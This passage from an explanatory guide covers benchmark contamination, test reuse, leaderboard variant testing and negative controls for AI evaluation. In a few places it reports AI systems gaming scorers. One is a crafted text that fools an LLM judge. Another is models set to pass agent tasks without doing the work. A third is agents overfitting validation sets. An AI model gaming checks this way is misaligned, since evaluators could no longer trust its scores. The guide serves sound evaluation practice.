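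For a test of 500 items and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable leak is 22% of the items. A 10% leak would probably go unnoticed, and detecting a 5% leak would take about 9,900 items. If the auditor must also estimate the average for unseen items from another 500 clean items, the smallest detectable leak rises to 31%. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula recommended the wrong sample size in all nine of their trials that met the conditions for a valid check. The formula is good enough to show that a check is too weak to be useful, but an auditor who wants to rely on a negative result should simulate the actual check on items with known exposure.

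A check that finds no leak can be weak evidence that a test is clean. If a check has a 30% chance of catching a leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it finds nothing 70% of the time on a leaked test and 95% of the time on a clean one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.36, which raises a prior of 50% that the test is clean to only 58%. Running several weak checks helps less than it seems to, because they may all miss the same paraphrased item.

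### Comparing old items with new ones

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on items it could have seen with its scores on items it could not. The easiest way is to split a test at the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. This requires an accurate cutoff and dated items, which regularly updated benchmarks provide. *Benchmark Contamination* treats a drop in scores after the cutoff as evidence of leakage rather than proof. Later items may be harder, and an item published after the cutoff may reuse older material.

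A new parallel test gives more control, because its writers can try to match the old items in style and difficulty. An early example is GSM1k (2024), a set of school mathematics problems written to match GSM8K. Some model families scored lower on it than on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) says that people now treat this gap as the strongest evidence that GSM8K leaked to those families, but that it has two possible explanations. The models may have memorised GSM8K's problems, or their developers may have tuned them heavily on problems of the same type. Removing leaked items from the training data would not help in the second case.

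*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the strongest recent study of this kind, uses both old and new coding tasks. The researchers disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near each bug. Software translated the agent's commands back to the original names, and the researchers used the repositories' own tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. An agent that relies only on understanding the code should do about as well on the disguised version as on the original.

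All four models did worse. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.0.

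The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, although the disguised versions took more steps. This supports their view that the loss on the old tasks came from familiarity, but the control is small. If the disguise had reduced success by the same proportion as on the old tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference that is easy to miss.

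A model can also be familiar with a repository even if no test item has leaked. For example, it can learn the names used in Django, a popular web framework, from Django's public code without seeing the bug or its fix. If the coding team works on Django, that knowledge is useful and the original score may be relevant. If the team works on private code, the score on disguised repositories is probably a better guide.

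The same distinction matters for search agents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) parallels BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, but uses only facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp, while people solved a similar number of questions on both tests and took about as long, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. But a model can know an old fact without having seen the test question, so the drop measures reliance on memory in general, and leakage may be only part of that.

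### Estimating the size of a leak

People served as the reference in that comparison. A model trained before the old items were public can do the same job. Take these scores:

| | Old items | New items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Reference model | 50% | 44% | 6 points |

The reference can't have learned the old items, so its 6-point drop suggests that the new ones are harder. Subtracting those 6 points from the 18-point gap leaves about 12 points of suspected leakage. Without that leakage, the model would have scored about 68% on the old items.

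The estimate assumes that the reference model was not trained on the old items. If those items came from older public sources, its training data may have included them. Part of its drop in score would then be due to leakage, and subtracting the whole drop would make the estimate too low.

It also assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally, which could mean by the same number of points or by the same proportional change in the odds of success. Here the choice hardly matters, because using odds gives a clean score of 67.5% instead of 68%. It matters more when scores are close to 100%. If the model had scored 92% on the new items, adding 6 points would predict a clean score of 98% on the old ones, while using odds would predict 93.6%.

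Even when both assumptions hold, leaked items may not account for all 12 points. The newer model may have learned facts from the period of the old items, or its developer may have tuned it for their format. The estimate is also noisy. With 500 old and 500 new items, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points if the four scores vary independently. With 100 of each, the interval includes zero.

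*CoEval* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to a small model trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on those and 74% on 100 fresh ones, while a clean base model scored 62.5% and 53%. Memorisation therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 26-point gap.

### Which claims survive

A leaked item raises a score only if the system would otherwise have failed it. In the worked example, a clean model would have solved 68% of the old items, so even perfect recall of leaked items would help on only about a third of them. If 5% of the items had leaked at random, the score would have risen by at most about 1.6 points. A rise of 12 points would require about 38% of them to have leaked.

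Leakage can be widespread and still explain very little of a high score. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 88% of its SWE-Bench-Pro score after the repositories' later commit history was removed. The web search comparison rules out only answers found during the test as an explanation for the score, because MedQA is old enough that it may also be in the training data.

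A claim that a system meets a fixed standard still holds if the score meets that standard without the suspected leakage. The model in the worked example scored 80% on the old items and 62% on 500 new ones. If promotion required 70%, the old score would no longer support it. If promotion required 55%, the team could leave the old items out of the claim, because the lower end of the confidence interval for the new score is about 58%.

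A claim that one system beats another can fail after a much smaller leak. The coding team's evidence was a split of 14 items to four in the candidate's favour. If the team finds that five of the 14 were in the candidate's training data, it should drop them, which leaves a split of nine to four. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so a leak of 1% of the 500 items removes the evidence for the claim. Dropping 50 leaked items that both agents solved would not have changed the split.

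If the team knows roughly how many items leaked but not which ones, it can assume the worst case: the candidate gained a point on every leaked item and the incumbent gained nothing. A 5% leak could then explain a lead of 2 percentage points, but not one of 8. This assumption is often too pessimistic, but the candidate's training data is usually more recent and so more likely to include the test. If only the incumbent's training data included the leaked items, the candidate's lead is stronger evidence than it looks.

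*Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises benchmark designers to build leak checks into a test and hold out some items. If the engineer who wrote the coding team's test had set aside 100 similar tasks, the team could now run both agents on them, provided it hadn't used them for tuning. Rule-out claims need less protection, since leakage tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is.

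## Accounting for repeated use of the same test

Repeated use can make a test a worse measure even if none of its items leaks. Suppose the engineer who wrote the coding team's test had kept its 500 tasks on a locked machine and told colleagues only the total scores. Each score would still give them a little information about those particular tasks. If they kept every change that raised the score and dropped every change that lowered it, they would gradually fit the agent to tasks they had never read.

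Sun and colleagues, who found the 20.7% rate of false promotions, trace such errors to three causes: picking the luckiest of several candidates, testing many times, and building later candidates from earlier results. Using new items in every round would prevent only the third kind of error.

### Luck, repetition and feedback

Suppose the team builds 20 variants of its agent, and each would solve exactly half of all tasks like those in the test. On 500 items, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best variant should score about 54%. On new items, it would average 50%. The lowest should score about 46%, which matters for rule-out claims. A developer that tests 20 versions of a model for a dangerous skill and releases the one with the lowest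 score will probably understate what that version can do.

Variants of one agent usually solve many of the same items, so they share much of the chance error in their scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 20 should score about 52%. The team can remove this bias by retesting the winner on items that weren't used to pick it.

Errors also accumulate when the team tests one candidate at a time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will pass one in 20 candidates that are no better than the incumbent. After 20 independent comparisons with such candidates, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64%, and after 50 it is 92%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so a team that plans 20 comparisons and permits a 5% overall error rate would test each at 0.25%. The correction also covers picking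 the best of several candidates, as long as every candidate counts as a comparison.

The correction fails when earlier results on the same items shape the candidates. For example, an attacker who can't read the questions on a 500-item yes-or-no test could submit 100 random sets of answers, each scoring about 50%, and reverse every answer in the sets that score below 50%. On average, the sets would then match the answer key on about 51.8% of questions. If the attacker then answered each question with the majority vote of the 100 sets, the combined answers should score about 64%, while the best single set would score only about 56%.

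The combined answers beat guessing by more than six standard errors, so they would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 101 comparisons. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tested their leaderboard design against this type of attack. An honest team wouldn't submit random answers, but a self-improving agent can produce a similar error unintentionally by combining many small changes that each scored slightly better on the same items.

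### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. Users enter a prompt and choose the better of two responses from anonymous models. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) says people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested many variants on LMArena's leaderboard and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion'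 Writeup* that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy it published in March 2024.

The two sides disagree most about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points for 20 in their main text. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely the simulated variants differ. Part of the simulated gain comes from finding a variant that really is better, which is a legitimate use of a test. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

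To isolate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes the better of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's smaller figure is plausible for models with more votes, which have less noisy scores.

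LMArena also points out that new users keep voting after a model's release, which doesn't happen with a fixed test. If 3,000 votes before release overstate a score by 11 points, and another 3,000 votes follow, the combined score is only about 5.5 points too high. Under a policy updated in April, LMArena, now called Arena, marks scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive (Arena, 2026). According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues wanted every score to stay public and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Leaving out the votes that guided the choice of variant would remove the bias in the score immediately.

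Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't show whether a developer has tuned a model to the kind of prompts that Arena users write. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the same source. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the real leaderboard. The result still shows that a model can improve much more on one source of prompts than it does elsewhere.

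### Limiting what each query reveals

A team can make a test last longer by learning less each time it uses it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout for this purpose. A program holds the secret items, and the team has a separate development set that it can use freely. The team also sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget in advance. The program then works as follows:

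1. The team asks for a candidate's score, and the program calculates it on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, the program returns the development score. It adds random noise to this comparison so that the team can't work out exactly where the secret score lies.
3. If the scores differ by more, the program returns the secret score with some noise added and deducts one from the budget.
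4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate scores 81% on development items and 80% on secret ones, the team receives the reply 81% and learns only that its development score was about right. If a later candidate scores 90% on development items but 81% on secret ones, the team receives a reply near 81% and loses one unit of budget. The budget therefore shrinks mainly when a query reveals overfitting.

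The guarantee uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect the program's replies. If B is the budget, σ the noise level and n the number of secret items, replacing one item can change the probability of any set of replies by a factor of at most e^(2B/σn). *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) explains that each reply from the secret set leaks information in two ways, by revealing that the scores differed and by revealing the noisy score. With a budget of 10 and a noise level of 2 points, the factor is about 1.1 for 10,000 items, but it is 7.4 for the coding team's 500 items, which gives almost no protection.

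Blum and Hardt's Ladder stores each participant's best score so far and doesn't need a development set. If a new submission beats that score by a clear margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one, as *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes. The attacker with 100 random sets of answers would get the same reply to nearly all of them. Without knowing which sets scored above 50%, they would have little to combine.

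The Ladder needs far fewer items than a leaderboard that must report every submission's score accurately, because it tracks only the best score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares how many items each needs for a fixed accuracy. In the worst case, the number of items must grow with the square root of the number of submissions if the leaderboard reports every score, but only with the logarithm of that number under the Ladder. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the square root by 10 but only doubles the logarithm.

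Participants can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and that halving the error takes about eight times as many items. A company has the same problem if five engineers each track their own best score so far and share what they learn.

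Detailed scores also weaken a leaderboard's protection against repeated use of its test. If the leaderboard reports results by task, a submission can be the best for some weighting of the tasks without being the best overall, so many more submissions get informative feedback. Allouah and Duchi attacked snapshots of four benchmarks by submitting random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models, then combining the rules that the feedback favoured. They counted a false winner when the combined rule beat every original model on the reused items but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, and in 95.2% when it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

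The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A team can still use scores by subskill, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend, to judge a finished agent, but it should withhold those scores from whoever is building the next candidate until it has finished using the test to decide promotions.

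### How much overfitting happens in practice

Heavily used benchmarks have held up better than this theory would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new version of CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet. Recent models lost the least, though they should have lost the most if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images. Each point of improvement on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

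Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that shows participants a public score during a contest but uses separate data for the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. There are exceptions, such as a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

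These results offer limited reassurance to a team with a small test. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so chance shifts a score by about a tenth as much as it would on a 500-item test. Human researchers also make fewer attempts than an automated search, and the models they submit tend to be similar, so chance affects their scores in much the same way.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested automated search by giving AI agents eight machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and training small language models. The agents ran up to several hundred experiments on each task and received a validation score after each one. Scores on held-out data closely followed the validation scores on all eight tasks. When the researchers replaced the score with a single bit indicating only whether the agent had beaten its previous best, the agents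 did as well or slightly better on held-out data, which is encouraging for any method that withholds scores.

Bertran and colleagues think the agents overfit so little because good strategies are short. To test this, they had one agent summarise a winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent then received the summary and the training data, but no validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it. Thirty-two tokens can specify a type of model and a few settings, but not the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

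They then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For some tasks they also reduced the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce six of the other 64. A team can use the same check when it suspects that a candidate's score depends on particular items, although the study tried it only on blatant cases.

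In most of these tasks the validation set had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score of an agent's best model can be from its true value when the agent receives one-bit feedback. With 5,000 examples, at most 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the basic form of the limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 examples, the limits are 7.5 and 14.9 points, which would be of little use to the coding team. The limit assumes that the agent's underlying model hasn't memorised the validation data.

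Automated searches don't always go this well. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed searches in which software chose a model's settings, and found overtuning in about 40% of them. Bertran and colleagues describe the damage as usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the search chose worse settings than the defaults.

A search can also reach a good result despite many false promotions. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, one rule promoted the highest scorer whenever it beat the incumbent. With 2,000 test items, the final program was truly 7.04 points better than the starting one, and the reused test overstated this gain by only 0.43 points. Yet about 19% of the promotions were false. The 2019 studies and Bertran and colleagues mostly measured how much reuse distorts overall results. A promotion claim concerns a single replacement,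 so it can be wrong even when the search as a whole has overfitted very little.

### Controlling false promotions in automated search

REUSE, the method Sun and colleagues propose, limits the chance of even one false promotion in an entire search. The system that proposes candidates can use development data freely, but after each round it receives only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, and no test scores.

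REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent using a one-sided version of the coding team's paired test. If the two agents were equally good, a split of 14 to 4 or better in the candidate's favour would occur about 1.5% of the time. How small this probability must be depends on how much the proposer could have learned from earlier decisions.

To calculate that, REUSE counts every possible history of decisions. With eight candidates a round, there are 81 possible histories before round 3: one with no promotions, 16 with one and 64 with two. The proposer knows nothing about the test except the history, so each history leads to candidates that it could have written down before the search began. REUSE can therefore treat all of these as comparisons planned in advance and divide the permitted error among them, as a Bonferroni correction would. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison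 receives the share

δ = α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the permitted chance of error for the whole search, K is the number of candidates per round, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. The first two factors make the shares add up to no more than α, however long the search runs. In the version below, half of each share goes to the paired test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

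The smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√(2d × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ n),

where n is the number of items and d is the fraction on which the two systems differ. Take 2,000 items, eight candidates a round, an α of 0.05, and systems that differ on 10% of items. In round 1, δ is about 0.0016 and the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points. By round 100, after three promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories of that kind, δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the smallest detectable gain is 6.0 points.

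These figures are approximations for large tests. If the systems differ on exactly 200 items, the candidate must win at least 123 of them under the exact test in round 1 (a lead of 2.3 points) and at least 157 in round 100 (a lead of 5.7 points).

The coding team's split of 14 to 4 wouldn't pass even in round 1 with only one candidate, where it would need 15 to 3. The team also can't apply REUSE to its past results, because REUSE accounts only for what a proposer could learn from promotion decisions, and the team's engineers saw the scores and may have studied individual failures.

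Sun and colleagues tried REUSE in searches of 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates a round from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They ran each method 30 times on tests of 2,000 items and 30 times on tests of 10,000. The results with 2,000 items were as follows.

| Promotion rule | True gain | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer that beats the incumbent | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
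| Paired test at 5%, with no correction | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| Paired test with a Bonferroni correction | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE made no false promotions with 10,000 items either. Thirty runs without a false promotion are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so confidence in REUSE depends mainly on its proof. The proof assumes that the test items are an independent sample and that the proposer has never had access to them. Leaked items violate the second assumption, and items that come in a few challenge families are less independent than they look.

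The Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, but it gained much less than REUSE with 2,000 items. With 10,000, it gained almost as much, 6.90 points against 7.19. The reason for the large gap on the smaller test isn't clear. With eight candidates tested in each round, REUSE is stricter under its formula than this Bonferroni rule from round 7 onwards, and from round 2 if it has already promoted a candidate. A more lenient test can therefore explain only the earliest promotions. Another difference in the set-up, such as which candidates reached the test, may have contributed.

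The experiment covers only the forest-cover task, and a stronger proposer might exploit the promotion decisions better. An agent benchmark also has fewer items and noisier results. A team that finds REUSE too demanding can still use the uncorrected paired test, which offers no guarantee for a long search but reduced the share of false promotions from 19% to about 2% in this experiment.

### Keeping a use log

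All these methods require a team to know how often it has used a test and what it learned each time. The team should start a log before the first query and have someone who isn't building candidates keep it. If the coding team had adopted REUSE with new tasks and reached round 12 without a promotion, the entry might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date, test version and harness version | 3 March, test 2.0 with 500 items, harness 1.4 |
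| Candidate and incumbent | Agent 5.2 against agent 4.8 |
| Candidates that reached the test | One, chosen from six on development tasks |
| Earlier results that shaped the candidate | The 11 earlier rejections |
| Who received feedback, and in what form | Two engineers, promotion decision only |
| Result, which the log keeper holds back | The candidate won 14 items and lost four |
| Pass mark and decision | At least 17 of the 18 items, rejected |

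The log must include failed candidates and abandoned runs, since leaving them out hides how many attempts it took to produce the winner. A run to debug the harness also counts if anyone building candidates sees its score. If people building candidates see a test item or its result in a log file, the log keeper should record that too and move the item to the development set.

Under REUSE, the error budget never reaches zero, but the smallest detectable gain keeps growing. The team should therefore decide in advance the smallest gain that would make a promotion worthwhile, and treat the budget as spent when REUSE can no longer detect it. Suppose the team wants to detect gains of 4 points, has 2,000 items, and expects its agents to differ on 10% of them. With an α of 0.05, the approximate formula gives the last round in which REUSE can detect such a gain.

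| Promotions so far | Last round with eight candidates tested per round | Last round with one candidate tested per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 332 |
| 1 | 8 | 33 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 |

Promotions use up the budget much faster than rejections do because they allow many more possible histories. Using development data to choose one candidate before each round makes the test last several times longer.

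With Thresholdout, the test is used up when it has given its preset number of replies from the secret test set. The one-bit Ladder that Bertran and colleagues used limits both queries and improvements, and a team must choose both limits before it starts. Under any method, the test is also used up once the people or software building candidates have seen scores or item results that the method was supposed to withhold.

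The coding team has no log for its 14-month-old test, and nobody can reconstruct one from memory. The team should no longer use the test to approve candidates, but it can use it for debugging and for rejecting weak agents. It should write new items before it makes another promotion claim.

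## Running negative controls and looking for defeaters

New items would protect the coding team against leaks and repeated use, but not against a scorer that passes agents that haven't done the work. The team can check for this fault by submitting something that should fail, which experimental scientists call a negative control. For example, a biologist who tests blood samples for a virus also runs pure water through the same procedure. If the water tests positive, the equipment may be contaminated or the procedure may react to something other than the virus. A patient's positive result then means little until the biologist finds the cause.

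A negative control for a benchmark is a run that lacks whatever the test is supposed to measure. Most need only a trivial program, so a team can repeat them whenever it changes the test or harness.

### Runs that should fail

An evaluator can remove the questions from a multiple-choice test and give the model only the answer options. If the model still beats random guessing, the options hint at the correct answers or the model has memorised the items. The coding team could similarly delete the bug report and give the agent only the repository. An agent that still fixes the right bug may have spotted it in the code, which is a real skill, or it may remember the fix.

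An evaluator can learn more by replacing material than by deleting it. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from reference material chosen for each question. Its controls shuffle the sentences, mask some names, swap in the material for a different question, or substitute random passages of the same length. The swapped-in material may still contain the answer, so the study also measures how often that happens.

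One way to test a benchmark's scorer is to give it the same answer to every prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used such "null models" to test three benchmarks in which a language model judges chat responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, texts that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. But a text crafted to mislead the judge won 86.5% after a correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above the best verified models on both. The judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, so these numbers are a poor guide to current judges. Still, a scorer can reject a naive control and accept a worthless answer, as this one did.

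Constant answers can also pass coding tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to rewrite a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and reported success for every input. The scorer checked the new program against the original, so a replacement that always reported success got full marks.

An agent that does nothing is the easiest control to run. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) considered this control for τ-bench, where agents serve the customers of a simulated airline or shop. The designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. On those tasks, the scorer passes an agent that leaves the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent therefore scored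 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On the shop tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 6%.

The same control can reveal steps that run in the wrong order. The scorer audited in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) gets the correct result by running the reference solution in the agent's environment, and it never undoes the changes. If the harness calls the scorer after the session has ended, the scorer reads the reference solution's result instead of the agent's, so even an agent that did nothing could pass.

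A tougher control is an agent that tries to pass without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gave three language models this goal on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. At least one model succeeded on 409 of them, or 22%. Another language model decided which passes were illegitimate, and a manual check of 49 of these tasks found no mistakes. The true share of vulnerable tasks may be higher, since other models or more attempts could find more.

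Many tests should include impossible tasks, because an agent should recognise a request that it can't or shouldn't carry out. But evaluators need to mix them with similar tasks that are possible, or an agent can do well by always refusing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents know when not to act. In 63% of the pairs, the agent can detect the problem before it starts work, and in the rest the problem emerges only as the agent uses its tools. If each pair contains one task to carry out and one to decline, and the agent must get both right, an agent that does nothing scores zero.

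*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 169 impossible tasks, with 48 answerable ones for comparison, to test marking schemes written by language models. One task was to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents Covid-19, based on documents that report no prevention trials. The marking scheme rewarded the answer "0.0%", so a response that gave this number scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response explaining that the documents don't support any number scored 36.

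How often dishonest answers beat such schemes depended heavily on how Qin and colleagues identified dishonesty. They kept the same 45 schemes, answers and scores, changed only the verifier, and got rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. An evaluator who reports a control's score should therefore also report how they decided the control had passed.

### An unchanged copy of the incumbent

For a promotion claim, the most relevant negative control is a copy of the incumbent, entered as a candidate. The copy can't be better, so any promotion it wins is false. If the coding team promotes whichever agent scores higher, a copy will win nearly half the time. If the team instead uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a copy would win four or more of 20 independent trials by chance only 1.6% of the time, so that many wins would suggest that something in the procedure favours candidates.

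The team must rerun the incumbent in each trial. If it reuses the score that got the incumbent promoted, the copy will tend to lose, because that score was probably a little lucky. If the copy clearly beats a score from last year, the harness or some service the agent relies on has probably changed.

Copies also show how many runs a comparison needs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the approximation

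runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation between identical runs)² ÷ (gap to detect)²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% false-alarm rate. If scores vary by 2 points between identical runs, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 16 runs of each agent, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes 64. More runs reduce only the noise between runs. They don't make up for having too few items.

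*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) shows why the number of runs matters. The researchers first compared an agent that had edited itself with the unchanged agent, using eight random starting conditions for each task. The gap between the agents varied from task to task, but almost all of that variation turned out to be noise. With 48 new starting conditions per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unchanged one 41.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points.

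### Runs that should succeed

A scorer that fails every agent would handle all the negative controls correctly. Evaluators therefore also need positive controls, which are runs that should succeed. The biologist's positive control is a sample to which she has added the virus.

The basic positive control for a benchmark is the reference solution. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* also requires the scorer to accept a correct answer in another accepted spelling, and plants defects in the scorer to see whether the controls detect them. A valid solution that differs from the reference can also expose tests that reject correct work, as some in SWE-bench Verified do.

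Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves each task automatically. Rerunning it regularly can catch tasks that break after release. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success on that section by 28 points.

A scorer that passes the reference solution can recognise a success, but a team that compares agents must also know that its test can detect a real gain. The team can check this by handicapping the incumbent, perhaps by halving its time limit, and comparing it with the full version as the candidate. The handicap should reduce performance by about the smallest gain the team cares about. If the test can't detect that gain, a finding of "no difference" between two agents is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

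A test can show no difference between conditions, with a narrow confidence interval, because the models' abilities have no effect on the scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment in which the difference between two conditions was zero for every model, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.007. The harness retried after each fault, and a preset sequence of faults determined the result unless a model explicitly skipped a step.

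### Reading a score alongside its control

Suppose a model scores 70% on a multiple-choice test and 40% with the questions removed. Subtraction gives 30%, which suggests that the model can really answer only 30% of the questions. But it may also be able to answer some or all of the 40% properly, even though it doesn't need to. If the shortcut works on 40% of items whether or not the model can answer them properly, then

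score = u + 0.4 × (1 − u),

where u is the share it can answer properly. A score of 70% then gives a u of 50%. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the two scores alone can't narrow it down.

Some researchers do use the plain difference. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a measure called selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang proposed for small classifiers that predict grammar from a language model's internal activations. The control gives each word a random label, and selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. This penalises a classifier that merely memorises words, but the difference isn't the share of grammar that the language model has learned.

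On τ-bench's airline tasks, subtracting the negative control's score gives the GPT-4o agent −3%, which makes no sense as a measure of ability. The agent may have passed only impossible tasks, or it may have failed all of those and solved 56% of the possible ones. Reporting results separately for possible and impossible tasks would show which is true.

A control's score also helps to estimate the chance that an unfit system passes, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If a company had required 35% on the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing would have passed every time, so a pass would have been no evidence that an agent was better than one that did nothing.

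### Checking the passes themselves

Even if all the controls give the right results, a particular pass by a real agent may be unsound. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, checked individual passes in four ways:

1. They ran the benchmark's own scorer again on the saved output.
2. They looked for the computation that had produced the answer.
3. They compared the agent's final message with what had happened.
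4. They checked whether five runs of the same agent all gave the same broad result (pass, partial or fail).

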